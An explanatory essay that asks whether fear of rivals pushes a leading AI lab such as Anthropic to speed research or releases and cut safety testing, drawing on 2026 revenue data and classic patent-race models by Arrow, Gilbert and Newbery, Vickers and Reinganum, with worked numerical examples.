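# Whether the threat of entry pushes a leading AI lab to race on capabilities

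## What it means for a threat of entry to set the pace

A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Building such a model takes a great deal of money and computing power, and a better one from another lab can draw customers away within weeks. Safety researchers and some of the labs' own chief executives worry that the labs therefore build and release models faster than anyone can make them safe. One version of this worry is that the leading lab has the most business to lose, so fear of being overtaken may be enough to make it hurry even while it is ahead.

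Since the 1960s, economists have asked whether a monopolist who fears a new competitor innovates more or less than one who feels secure, and they have not settled on an answer. For AI labs, a further question is whether any extra speed comes from spending less time checking models for dangers.

### Leader, challenger and threat

The leading lab, or incumbent, is the developer that now earns the most from the best or most widely used models and has the most to lose if another firm passes it. A challenger is a firm that could take the lead, whether or not it already sells models. The threat of entry is the chance, as the leading lab sees it, that a challenger will take business from it. The lab's view matters because managers act on what they believe about their rivals, so a challenger they have overlooked will not make them hurry, however good its model is.

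A rival already takes sales from the leader, and the losses show up in the leader's accounts. A threat of entry concerns sales the leader has not yet lost. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a very small rival so far but may be a serious threat. Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for American businesses, publishes figures on what its customers buy. Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption* reports that SpaceXAI's Grok models took only 2.2% of spending on tokens, the small units of text by which labs bill. But SpaceXAI was also the fastest-growing vendor on the platform that month, and it owns so much computing capacity that it is Anthropic's largest supplier.

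In the textbook case, the entrant sells nothing until it enters. Nearly every plausible challenger in AI already sells something, so "entry" here has to include an existing seller's move into the leader's best business.

### Who leads at the end of 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the leader by revenue, having passed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, during 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the change using run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when OpenAI's was roughly $40 billion. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic's latest run rate is $81 billion,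 according to a company filing cited in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

These figures overstate the gap because the two companies count revenue differently. Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales, according to the Russian-language report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a hostile commentary on OpenAI's finances, says that investors heard a figure of $70 billion in September, which was later replaced by one of about $50 billion, and that the difference was attributed to partners' gross revenue. If that is right, OpenAI would be much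 closer behind Anthropic if both used Anthropic's method.

Payment data show the same pattern as revenue. The German stock-market article *Anthropic Aktie* reports that 44.8% of firms in Ramp's sample pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI. It also reports that Anthropic received 58.7% of the spending in the week to 15 November, compared with OpenAI's 37.2%. Ramp's customers include many technology and growth companies, so the sample does not represent American business as a whole. One percent of firms supply 80% of the two labs' revenue, so a few large buyers could change these numbers considerably.

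Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's earliest backers, argues in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* that the volume of tokens is a better indicator of long-term leadership than earnings, and that OpenAI is gaining share of that volume because it charges less. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the two measures can give different results. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* gives the example of Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests among models. In August, open models, which anyone can download and modify, processed more than half of the text there, while Anthropic collected nearly two-thirds of the spending. Earnings are the better guide here because the argument depends on what the leader stands to lose.

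Anthropic leads but is not dominant. A dominant firm could raise its prices or stop improving its product without losing much business, but Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus model by 20% in September. OpenAI's share of what businesses spend on the two labs rose from about 20% in January to nearly 60% in the weeks after it launched GPT-6, according to a Wall Street Journal chart that Freedom Bunker describes. That share fell back to the mid-30s after customers received GPT-6.2 coolly. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic" in *Artificial Intelligence markets*. It also finds that developers offering the best performance for the price keep that position for only a few months, and that the number who reach it has grown from two to eight in three years. Its economists still expect the risks to competition to grow, because a few firms control the chips, cloud services and data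 that every lab needs.

### Why pace is different from price

Economists usually welcome a threat of entry, because it can hold down prices before anyone has entered. Suppose an incumbent makes a product for $10 and would earn the most by charging $18. A newcomer could make the same product for $12. If the incumbent charges more than $12, the newcomer can undercut it and still make money. So the incumbent charges just under $12 to keep the newcomer out.

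This works only if the newcomer can enter quickly and leave again without heavy losses. Otherwise the incumbent can charge $18 and cut its price only when a newcomer arrives, and a newcomer who foresees this will stay away. Entry at the front of AI is expensive and hard to reverse. Hürriyet Daily News reports that Anthropic alone has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers. Even so, the OECD estimates that language models of a given quality cost nearly 80% less in April 2026 than in January 2024. Over the same period, the number of developers working on such models for tasks like reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, so actual rivalry, along with cheaper computing, probably explains more of the fall than the threat of entry does.

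A lower price benefits the buyer directly, whatever causes it. The effects of faster releases are harder to judge. Buyers get a better model sooner, and people who never bought it may also gain, for instance if it helps to find a medicine. But a dangerous model can hurt those people too. When Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public in October, it conceded that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer could cover, and possibly what the whole insurance industry could. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the passage. Losses that a company can neither pay nor insure fall on the victims, and a company that cares only about its own profit has no reason to count them when it picks a release date.

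The contrast is imperfect, because cheap tokens put capable models into more hands, including those of people who mean harm. Still, the standard case for potential competition is based on what buyers gain, so we can't use it to judge whether a faster leading lab is good for everybody else.

### Three kinds of speed

"Racing" can mean increasing research speed, which is how fast a lab raises the capability of its best internal model. It can also mean moving up release timing, which is when the lab makes a finished model available to customers. Or it can mean cutting safety testing time, which is how long the lab spends finding and fixing dangers in a candidate model before releasing it.

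A lab can move quickly on research and slowly on release. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that by June 2026 Anthropic had built a model called Mythos but had not released it widely, and was using it with partners to find and close security holes in software. Months of restricted access may go partly into testing, but they may also go into giving partners time to repair their software or waiting for enough computing capacity to serve everyone, so the delay does not show how long Anthropic tested the model.

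Suppose a lab has a candidate model on 1 March and starts selling it ten weeks later, on 10 May, after spending four of those weeks on safety tests. The lab could release the model three weeks earlier by securing servers sooner, without shortening the tests. It could also keep the release date but spend two of the four testing weeks improving the model's coding instead, which would halve the testing time, and no one could tell from the release date.

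Launch counts have the same weakness. NDTV cites a Nikkei tally in which ten Chinese companies launched 16 models in September 2026, and puts the major American labs at 10 to 12 or more, including variants and updates. Labs could release that many models at almost any research speed and with any amount of testing.

Fear of a rival could speed up research but delay release. American labs accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A lab that believes rivals do this has a reason to work faster on its next model but wait longer before releasing it.

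### The claim as four premises

The claim that a threat of entry makes the leading lab race, at the expense of safety, needs all of the following to be true:

1. A threatened leader loses more by standing still than an unthreatened one.
2. It therefore develops or releases models sooner.
3. Part of the time saved comes out of safety testing.
4. The threat is the cause, and not revenue goals, scientific ambition, rivalry between states or AI-assisted research.

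More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News. This supports the first premise, since a lab that skipped a few releases would soon have nothing current to sell. But some of that revenue comes from customers who switched from an old Claude model to a new one and would have kept paying for the old one if nothing better had appeared anywhere. A secure monopolist's new product partly replaces profit the firm already earns, which economists call the replacement effect. The swing to OpenAI after GPT-6 is better evidence because it shows spending moving between companies. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports, using Ramp's data, that business spending on AI rose only 1.65% in October. Slower growth should increase the pressure on the leader, because a challenger's gains then come more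 directly from the leader's sales.

The second premise does not necessarily follow from the first. A leader with much to lose may try preemption, which means investing or releasing earlier than it otherwise would to get ahead of a rival. But it may also cut prices, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in the summer and autumn of 2026, or bundle its models with other services to make it hard for customers to leave. Price cuts and bundling protect revenue without bringing any model out sooner.

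A faster lab also doesn't have to test less, because it can buy more chips, hire more people or run its tests side by side. But Anthropic warns in its filing that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals who take fewer, Hürriyet Daily News reports. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it also says its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place. These warnings are weak evidence for the third premise. Companies that sell shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, and a warning that safety could slow a company down does not establish that it has given up safety to go faster.

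The fourth premise looks the hardest to establish, because the other causes are real and hard to separate from the threat of entry. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI ended November nearly 20% below its internal revenue outlook for the quarter, with about $750 billion in computing commitments to meet by the end of the decade. A company with commitments that large would want new models to sell even if it had no competitors. Governments also push labs to move quickly. President Trump, who mainly has China in mind, has told the American labs that they cannot slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins". That pressure applies to every American lab, whether or not it is in the lead.

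Motives other than profit also affect a lab's pace. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A lab with such a purpose might hold back where an ordinary company would not, or it might equally hurry because its staff think the technology is safer in their hands than in a competitor's.

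AI-assisted research is the alternative explanation that is hardest to separate from the threat of entry. If a lab's own models write its code and run its experiments, research speeds up even if the lab fears its rivals no more than before. But that fear may be why the lab automates its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. If he is right, automation is one way the threat speeds up research, and an analyst who subtracted its effect would underestimate the threat's effect.

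### The right comparison

All four premises compare the leading lab facing the threat with the same lab at the same moment without it. Nobody can observe both situations. Comparing the leader with its challenger is unreliable because Anthropic and OpenAI differ in much more than their rank. In the third quarter Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15% and OpenAI's was minus 109%, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, so OpenAI may hurry for reasons unrelated to being second. Comparing a lab with its own past is not much more reliable, because the labs' chips, their staff and the amount of research their models could do for them changed along with the competition between 2025 and 2026.

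Suppose the leading lab tests each model for six weeks and its challenger tests for four. If the leader would have tested for nine weeks without a challenger, the threat of entry has shortened its testing by three weeks, even though it still tests longer than its challenger. Ranking labs by testing time would not reveal this reduction. Such a ranking could also wrongly suggest that the threat has shortened testing at a lab that has always tested for only two weeks and would do so even with the market to itself.

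## Why a threatened monopolist outbids its challenger

Economists can use models to compare a leader that faces a threat of entry with the same leader left alone. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) concluded that a monopolist with no challenger gains less from an invention than an inventor in a competitive industry does. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that a monopolist gains more from an invention than a firm trying to enter its market. The two conclusions are compatible because only the second assumes a threat of entry.

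### A monopolist with no challenger

Arrow considered inventions that make an existing product cheaper to produce. Suppose a monopolist earns P with the old method and would earn P′ with the new one. The invention is worth only P′ − P to the monopolist, because it would have earned P without it. This is the replacement effect, a name Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, credits to the economist Jean Tirole.

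Arrow compared this monopolist with an inventor who serves a competitive industry, where firms sell at cost and have no monopoly profit to lose. The inventor owns the new method and charges the firms a royalty on every unit they make with it. A drastic invention is so much better than the old method that its owner can charge the full monopoly price, so the inventor collects all of P′. If the invention is non-drastic, the royalty can't exceed the saving per unit, or firms would go back to the old method.

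In a made-up market, the price is 100 minus the number of units sold, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist does best by selling 20 units at 80 each, which earns it 400. If an invention cuts the unit cost to 40, the monopolist sells 30 units at 70 each and earns 900, a gain of 500 before research costs. In a competitive industry, firms would sell 40 units at 60 each, and the inventor could collect 800 by charging a royalty of 20 per unit.

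The monopolist gains less partly because it restricts its sales to keep the price up. It can apply the saving of 20 to at most 30 units, while the competitive industry applies it to 40.

If the invention cuts the unit cost to 10 instead, the monopoly price is 55, which is below the old cost of 60, so the invention is drastic. The inventor collects 2,025, while the monopolist gains 1,625. The difference is the 400 the monopolist already earned. Arrow proved that this difference grows with the size of the improvement until it equals the entire old profit. But the ratio between the two gains shrinks, here from 1.6 to about 1.25, so the replacement effect does relatively little to discourage very large improvements.

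Arrow assumed that only the monopolist can invent. He wrote that a temporary monopoly, which new firms can end with inventions of their own, is "more nearly competitive than monopolistic". By that standard the leading AI lab, Anthropic, is closer to his competitive case, so his result gives no reason to expect it to put less effort into inventing. The replacement effect still applies in part, since new Claude models take some sales from old ones.

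### Adding a challenger

Gilbert and Newbery let a second firm compete for the invention. The challenger can enter the market only if it wins the patent, so the monopoly continues if the incumbent wins. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) describes their model as an auction in which each firm bids the most it would spend on research and the higher bidder gets the patent.

Let M be the profit of a monopolist that owns the invention. If the challenger wins, let D be what the incumbent still earns and E what the challenger earns. The challenger starts with nothing, so the patent is worth E to it. The incumbent earns M if it wins and D if it loses, so the patent is worth M − D to it. The incumbent is willing to pay at least as much as the challenger when

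M − D ≥ E, which is the same as M ≥ D + E.

So the incumbent wins, or at least ties, whenever one monopolist earns at least as much as two competing firms together. Economists call this the efficiency effect. The condition usually holds because a monopolist with both production methods could produce what the two firms would produce and collect their combined profit. It can often earn more by raising the price or making every unit with the cheaper method.

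The incumbent's old profit, P, does not appear in this condition because a threatened monopolist that fails to invent can't keep it. Its profit falls to D, whereas a secure monopolist that fails to invent still earns P.

Suppose the challenger in the example wins the method that costs 40 while the incumbent still has the one that costs 60. The firms then compete by choosing how much to produce (Cournot competition). The challenger sells about 27 units and the incumbent about 7, at a price of roughly 67.

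| | New unit cost 40 | New unit cost 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monopolist's profit before the invention | 400 | 400 |
| Monopolist's profit with the invention | 900 | 2,025 |
| Incumbent's profit if the challenger wins | 44 | 0 |
| Challenger's profit if it wins | 711 | 2,025 |
| **Gain to a secure monopolist** | **500** | **1,625** |
| **Gain to a threatened monopolist** | **856** | **2,025** |

With the smaller improvement, the threatened monopolist would pay up to 856 and the challenger up to 711, so the incumbent can outbid it by about 144 (the figures are rounded). Of that margin, 133 comes from avoiding waste, because if the challenger entered, the incumbent would still make some units at a cost of 60 that could be made at 40. The other 11 comes from the higher price that a monopolist can charge.

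The threat of entry raises the incumbent's gain from 500 to 856. The increase of 356 is the profit the incumbent would lose to entry, which would cut its old profit from 400 to 44. With the drastic invention, entry would eliminate all 400, so the incumbent's gain rises from 1,625 to 2,025. But the challenger would also pay 2,025, because it would have the market to itself. A drastic invention therefore gives both firms a strong reason to win but neither an advantage in the bidding.

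Gayle (2001), in *Market Structure and Product Innovation*, names these two gains separately. The "profit incentive" is what the incumbent gains when it has no rivals (500 in the example). The "competitive threat" is what it gains by winning rather than losing to a rival (856). The claim that fear makes a leader race depends on the competitive threat being larger.

The efficiency effect may not hold in AI, for two reasons. A leading lab may not have enough chips to serve both its own customers and the challenger's, and so couldn't earn the profit from both groups. Some buyers may also want a second supplier so that they can keep working if one lab fails. The challenger would then earn money that the leader could not have earned, and the two firms together could make more than the leader would alone.

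A new AI model is a new product as well as a cheaper way of doing an old task. Gilbert says this makes the comparison harder because a firm can sell its old and new products side by side at different prices. A monopolist may profit more from a new product than a newcomer with nothing else to sell, but the new product can also take sales from the old one. Gayle repeats the argument that IBM held back its personal computers to protect its mainframes, and then lost ground to entrants such as Compaq. In his own model, where luck also affects who invents first, an incumbent tends to spend less than an entrant when the new product competes with its existing one.

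### From a higher bid to a faster pace

Firms in the auction compete with money, but in a related model by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, which Vickers discusses, a firm that spends more on research invents sooner. To stop the challenger, the incumbent has to invent just before the challenger could profitably do so. The incumbent's pace therefore depends on how much the challenger is willing to spend. Similarly, in the auction example, the incumbent would pay 856 if it had to, but it needs to pay only slightly more than 711.

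Suppose the research costs 600. A secure monopolist would not do it, because the invention would bring in only 500. A challenger would, because it would earn 711. The threat of entry therefore leads the monopolist to do the research first. It ends up with 300, which is less than the 400 it earned before but far more than the 44 it would have after entry.

If the invention cost 750, the challenger would lose money even if it won. If the incumbent knows this, it faces no threat, and nobody makes the invention. If the invention cost 300, even a secure monopolist would make it, so the threat could change only the timing. The threat of entry increases research most on projects that are worth the cost to a challenger but not to an unthreatened leader.

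Gilbert and Newbery assume that only the winner pays its bid. A real lab can't recover what it spent on chips and researchers because another lab got there first. Vickers shows that if both firms lose what they spend, the outcome depends on who commits first:

- If the incumbent commits first, it must spend about 711 to keep the challenger out.
- If the challenger commits first, it spends nothing, because it knows the incumbent will outspend it. The incumbent then wins for almost nothing.

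In both cases the incumbent has more to gain than the challenger, but it hurries only when it has to commit first. Vickers finds neither order of commitment satisfactory for a race. AI labs often commit money before they know what their rivals have built, because they reserve computing capacity long before they train the models that will use it. This makes expensive preemption more plausible for them than for a firm that could wait and respond.

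The auction also assumes that the firm that spends more always invents first. *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) found that when invention is uncertain, the incumbent may win less than half the time.

### If the loser can buy the invention

In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982), Stephen Salant objected that the result depends on a ban on selling the invention. He argued that if firms can transfer patents, the firm that is better at research always wins the race, and preemption never occurs.

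Suppose the challenger in the example wins the patent and offers to sell it to the incumbent. The challenger won't accept less than the 711 it could earn by entering, and the incumbent won't pay more than 856. If they split the difference, the price is 783. Winning the patent is therefore worth 783 to the challenger. It is also worth 783 to the incumbent, which would otherwise have to buy the patent at that price. The incumbent no longer has more to gain than the challenger, so the firm with the cheaper research wins.

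Suppose the incumbent has to spend 100 more than the challenger to do the same research. If patents can't be sold, the incumbent still wins the patent, because 856 minus 100 is more than the challenger's 711. If patents can be sold, the challenger wins, because both firms value the patent at 783 and the incumbent's research costs more. The monopoly survives even then, because both firms gain from agreeing on a sale that avoids competition.

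Gilbert and Newbery replied in 1984 that firms able to bargain over a patent should also be able to bargain over the means of research. The incumbent could buy the challenger's better research methods before the race and still preempt the challenger. The firms' choice of bargain depends on what each would cost to arrange.

Vickers mostly agrees with Gilbert and Newbery. He expects competition authorities to block a sale that preserves a monopoly. He also thinks incumbents are often at least as good at research as their challengers because they have more experience, in which case preemption is compatible with efficient research. But he notes that some of a firm's skill comes from things it can't sell, such as experience, and that buying one rival is futile if there are many others.

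Salant's objection weakens the claim about who wins more than the claim about pace. If the invention can be sold, the incumbent's gain falls from 856 to 783, still well above the secure monopolist's 500, and the challenger's gain rises from 711 to 783. In AI, the leading lab would probably struggle to buy exclusive rights to its main challenger's best model, because regulators might object and other challengers would remain.

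### More than one challenger and more than one way in

More challengers do not necessarily weaken the argument. If ten firms want the same patent and each would earn 711 from it, the incumbent still has to bid only slightly more than 711. Preemption is much harder when there are several patents and any one of them would let a challenger into the market, because the incumbent has to block every route.

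Vickers considers a case in which several patents each cover a method exactly as good as the incumbent's. With the same demand as before and a unit cost of 60, the monopolist earns 400. After entry, each firm would earn 178. Keeping the challenger out is therefore worth 222 to the incumbent. If there is one patent, the incumbent has to pay 178 for it, which is worthwhile. If there are two, it has to pay 178 for each, or 356 in total, so it does better to let the challenger in.

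This result depends on how hard the firms would compete after entry, and fierce competition can make preemption easier. If the firms would cut prices until almost no profit was left, each patent would be worth very little to the challenger, so the incumbent could afford to buy them all.

An incumbent that blocks every current route to entry may still face new ones later. Gilbert and Newbery also considered this case, with new patent opportunities in every period and some chance that the incumbent misses one. As Vickers points out, the incumbent has to keep preempting indefinitely.

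Kiedaisch (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights in a Quality-Ladder Model with Persistent Leadership*, shows that a leader can keep preempting challengers even when there are always more of them. In his model, each invention improves on the one before it, and anyone may try to make the next. Without pressure from entrants, the leader would have less reason to invent than they do, because of the replacement effect. With free entry, the leader does all the research, because keeping the lead is worth more to it than taking the lead is worth to an entrant. A leader that makes two inventions in a row can charge the full monopoly price, while an entrant with only the latest invention has to compete with the firm it has just overtaken.

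The leader in this model moves first and can discourage entrants by doing more research, because each firm's research becomes more expensive as the industry does more of it. Something similar could happen in AI if a leading lab's demand for chips and researchers made both more expensive for other labs. Kiedaisch also finds that the leader does less research when entry becomes less attractive, since it then needs less research to keep entrants out. This is the clearest theoretical support for the idea that the threat of entry itself determines how much research the leader does.

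Having several incumbents complicates this result, which matters for AI because Anthropic already shares the market with OpenAI and others. Keeping out a newcomer helps every incumbent, but only one of them pays for it. In the example, two incumbents with a unit cost of 60 earn 178 each, and a third firm with the same cost would reduce this to 100 each. Either incumbent would therefore pay at most 78 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay up to 100 to get in. Together the incumbents would pay up to 156, but each would prefer the other to pay.

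The incumbents' incentives change when the invention is a real improvement, because the winner also gets ahead of the other incumbent. By Vickers's formulas, either incumbent in the example outbids the newcomer once the invention lowers the unit cost by more than about 3. If the new cost is 40, an incumbent would pay up to 686 and the newcomer up to 625. So where several labs lead the market, each may have little reason to stop a newcomer whose model is about as good as its own, but a strong reason to be first with a much better one.

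### What takes the place of a patent in AI

In Gilbert and Newbery's model, the incumbent wins an exclusive right that shuts the challenger out. A leading lab's advantage is less secure, because rivals can often match its AI model within months. Gilbert concludes that without exclusive rights, more competition can reduce research, because each firm expects to share the benefits with others that invent the same thing.

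In the example, suppose the challenger is certain to develop the method that costs 40, whatever the incumbent does. If the incumbent develops it too, each firm earns 400. If it doesn't, it earns 44. Developing the method is therefore worth 356 to the incumbent, compared with 500 to a secure monopolist. If the research costs 450, it would be worthwhile for a secure monopolist but not for the threatened incumbent. So when the method isn't exclusive to one firm, a threat of entry can make the leader do less research.

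But the first lab to build a better model has it to itself until the others catch up. Suppose an invention stays useful for two years and the second firm always catches up after six months. Being first then matters for a quarter of the invention's life. Compared with being second, it is worth a quarter of 856, or 214, to the incumbent and a quarter of 711, or about 178, to the challenger, so the incumbent still has more to gain. Because both firms will have the invention eventually, this gain comes only from getting it sooner.

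So the value of a lead depends on how long it lasts relative to how long a model earns money. Bessen and Maskin (1999), in *Sequential innovation, patents and imitation*, cite an estimate that Japanese firms took just over a year to imitate new semiconductors commercially in the 1960s, and say the delay in software is sometimes shorter. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a four-month lead covers much of its useful life, even though it is far shorter than a patent.

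Gilbert names two things besides patents that can protect an inventor: secrecy and large investments that an imitator would also have to make. Secrecy gives AI labs only partial protection. Arrow had observed that using information productively reveals at least some of it, and that workers spread it when they change employers. Distillation, in which a rival trains on a model's outputs, is a modern example of information being revealed through use. The cost of computing capacity keeps out small firms, but it does little to stop a challenger such as SpaceXAI, which has plenty of capacity.

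A lead could also last longer if it reinforced itself. If switching were hard, customers who chose the first good model would stay after others caught up. But business spending swung towards OpenAI after GPT-6 and then partly back, so many customers seem able to switch easily. User data might give the lab with the most users a more lasting advantage, if it helps that lab improve its next model in ways that rivals can't copy.

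AI-assisted research could be the strongest substitute for a patent. If a lab's best model helps it build the next one, a small lead today could become a larger lead next year. Being first would then be worth much more than a few months of extra sales. This would bring the race closer to Gilbert and Newbery's auction, in which the winner keeps the whole prize. The effect depends on how much faster the research becomes and whether rivals can get similar help from their own models.

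A lab has to release a model to gain users, collect their data and make it inconvenient for them to leave, but it can use a model for its own research without releasing it. A leader that fears losing customers therefore has a reason to release early, while one that fears falling behind in AI-assisted research has a reason to speed up its internal work.

A very strong advantage could remove the threat of entry. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues note in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that in models without uncertainty, even an arbitrarily small advantage lets the leader behave like a monopolist and still preempt its rival. Kiedaisch finds something similar when entrants have to pay to catch up before they can work on the next invention. If the leader is fully protected against imitation, it can keep them out without doing any research, and innovation stops.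 User data or AI-assisted research would therefore make the leader hurry only if the challenger still had a realistic chance of overtaking it.

### Inventions the leader never uses

A patent keeps others out even if its owner never uses the invention. Gilbert and Newbery concluded that a monopolist may therefore do research to prevent entry and then shelve the result. Norbäck, Olofsson and Persson (2020) call such inventions "sleeping patents".

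The simplest case is a patent on a method worse than the one the monopolist already uses. In the example, suppose the patented method has a unit cost of 70. The monopolist wouldn't use it, because its own unit cost is 60. But a challenger with the patent could enter and earn 44, which would reduce the monopolist's profit from 400 to 278. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 122 for the patent, while the challenger would pay at most 44, so the monopolist buys the patent and keeps using its old method.

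The monopolist may patent a better method and not use it. Suppose the method with a unit cost of 40 also needs new equipment that costs 550. If the monopolist used it, its profit would be 900 minus 550, or 350, which is less than the 400 it already earns. The challenger has no existing profit to lose, so it would enter with the method and earn 711 minus 550, or 161. Keeping the challenger out is worth 356 to the monopolist, which therefore gets the patent and leaves the method unused. Without a challenger, the monopolist would not have done the research at all, so the threat of entry has sped up research without benefiting customers.

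For a lab, the equipment could stand for the cost of serving a new model to millions of users, or for the harm to its business if the model proved dangerous. But shelving a model doesn't stop others from building a similar one, so the shelved model could deter a challenger only if the lab would release it in response to entry. In the example, using the new method adds 500 to a monopolist's profit but only 356 to the profit of an incumbent whose challenger already uses it. If the leader shelves the model because releasing it costs more than 500, it won't release it after entry either. A challenger that understands this won't be deterred by the shelved model.

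Labs sometimes finish a model and hold it back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but without an exclusive right they need some other reason, such as a shortage of servers or fear of distillation. Meanwhile, the lab can use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. A threatened lab can therefore gain from speeding up its research even when it doesn't plan to release the result soon.

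## When invention is uncertain: Reinganum's reply

In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, the firm willing to spend the most on research is sure to get the invention. In real research, a firm can outspend its rival and still come second. In 1983 the economist Jennifer Reinganum published a model in which spending more only improves a firm's chance of inventing first. When the improvement is large, the incumbent in her model spends less on research than its challenger.

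This result doesn't rule out the idea that a threatened leader races, because a leader can spend less than its challenger and still spend far more than it would without one.

### A race in which money buys a chance

Each firm chooses a success rate, which is its chance per year of making the invention, given that nobody has made it yet. A firm with a rate of 0.2 would need five years on average if it worked alone. If the incumbent's rate is 0.2 and the challenger's is 0.3, their combined rate is 0.5, so one of them succeeds after two years on average, and the incumbent has a 40% chance of being first.

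Each increase in a firm's rate adds more to its yearly cost than the last one did. Both firms keep paying until one of them succeeds. In the meantime, the incumbent earns its old profit and the challenger earns nothing. The firms choose their rates at the same time.

Suppose the invention is drastic, so the winner gets the whole market and the loser gets nothing. Let V be the value of winning, π the incumbent's old profit per year, r the discount rate and c(x) the yearly cost of a success rate x. The incumbent's rate is x_I and the challenger's is x_C. At the start of the race, the two firms' positions are worth

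W_I = (π + x_I V − c(x_I)) / (r + x_I + x_C)

W_C = (x_C V − c(x_C)) / (r + x_I + x_C).

The top of each fraction is what the firm can expect per year while the race lasts. The bottom is larger when the race is likely to end sooner, because the firm then collects that amount for less time. Each firm raises its rate until the cost of a little more research equals what success would add to its present position:

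c′(x_I) = V − W_I and c′(x_C) = V − W_C.

Winning is worth the same V to both firms, so the one with the more valuable present position spends less. Vickers proves that the incumbent's position is the more valuable one. Suppose the incumbent spent at least as much as the challenger. Its position would then be worth no more than the challenger's. But the incumbent could spend at the challenger's rate instead, which would give it the same cost, at least as good a chance of winning, and the old profit as well. Its position would then be worth more, which is a contradiction.

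The same argument works with several challengers. If the incumbent is one of five firms in the race, its chance of winning is less than one in five.

This is Arrow's replacement effect applied to the timing of invention. The incumbent's old profit stops when somebody succeeds, so if it spends a little less on research, it is less likely to win but can expect to keep that profit for longer. The challenger has no such profit, so it lacks this reason to spend less.

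For smaller inventions, the efficiency effect gives the incumbent a reason to invest more, because it also wants to avoid sharing the market. Reinganum showed that the old profit still matters more when an invention is just short of drastic. According to the summary of her result in Henkel et al.'s *And the Winner Is Acquired*, the incumbent invests more than the entrant only if the innovation is incremental.

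### The 1984 exchange

In their 1982 paper, Gilbert and Newbery argued informally that preemption would still occur under uncertainty. Reinganum concluded that it would not, and that people therefore "need worry far less about persistent monopoly". Gilbert and Newbery answered her in the *American Economic Review* in March 1984, and the journal printed her reply in the same issue. Vickers describes the exchange.

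Gilbert and Newbery said that the two models give different results because of who moves first, not because of uncertainty. In their model, the incumbent moves first and can commit to whatever spending would make entry unprofitable, whereas in Reinganum's both firms choose at once. To support the point, they constructed a race with no uncertainty in which both firms choose at once, and the challenger was more likely to win. Vickers adds that an incumbent facing uncertainty might still preempt if it could move first and commit itself.

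In making this defence, Gilbert and Newbery granted that their result depends on the incumbent moving first, and that the main issue is whether its commitment is credible. They still thought an incumbent naturally moves first because it is already in the market. Reinganum replied that one could just as well argue that the challenger moves first, since the incumbent may not know the challenger exists until the challenger invests.

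Vickers thinks both sides were partly right. The order of moves matters a lot, so Reinganum overstated her case when she attributed the whole disagreement to uncertainty. But she found a real reason for an incumbent to hold back, which models without uncertainty leave out.

In AI, neither the leader nor the challenger clearly moves first. Announcing a huge chip contract seems to commit a lab publicly, but its rivals can't see how it will divide the chips between research and serving customers. Labs also know about most of their challengers long before a new model appears, so Reinganum's example of an unseen entrant is less likely at the front of the field. Of the simple cases, the closest is probably the one in which both firms choose at once, each with a rough idea of what the other is doing.

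### Less than the challenger, but more than before

The 1984 exchange was about whether the incumbent invests more than the challenger. Reinganum's model can also show how much more the incumbent invests than it would without a challenger.

The leader's spending depends on the gap between the value of winning and the value of its present position. In this model, a challenger lowers the value of the present position, because the leader may lose it at any time, but doesn't change the value of winning. The gap therefore grows, and the leader spends more.

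The market from the auction example, where the leader earns 400 a year with a unit cost of 60, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, the new method has a unit cost of 40, and achieving a success rate of x costs 10,000 times x² per year. If the leader won, it would earn 900 a year, which has a present value of 9,000. If a challenger won, it would earn 711 a year, worth about 7,110, and the leader would earn 44 a year, worth about 440.

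Without a challenger, the leader's position is worth about 6,100, so success would add about 2,900. The leader chooses a rate of 0.145. It has no reason to go higher, because raising its yearly chance of success by another percentage point would cost about 29, which is also the expected gain (1% of 2,900).

With a challenger, the leader's position is worth only about 3,500. Success would now add about 5,500, and the leader raises its rate to 0.275. Its yearly research spending rises from about 210 to 755, more than its current profit.

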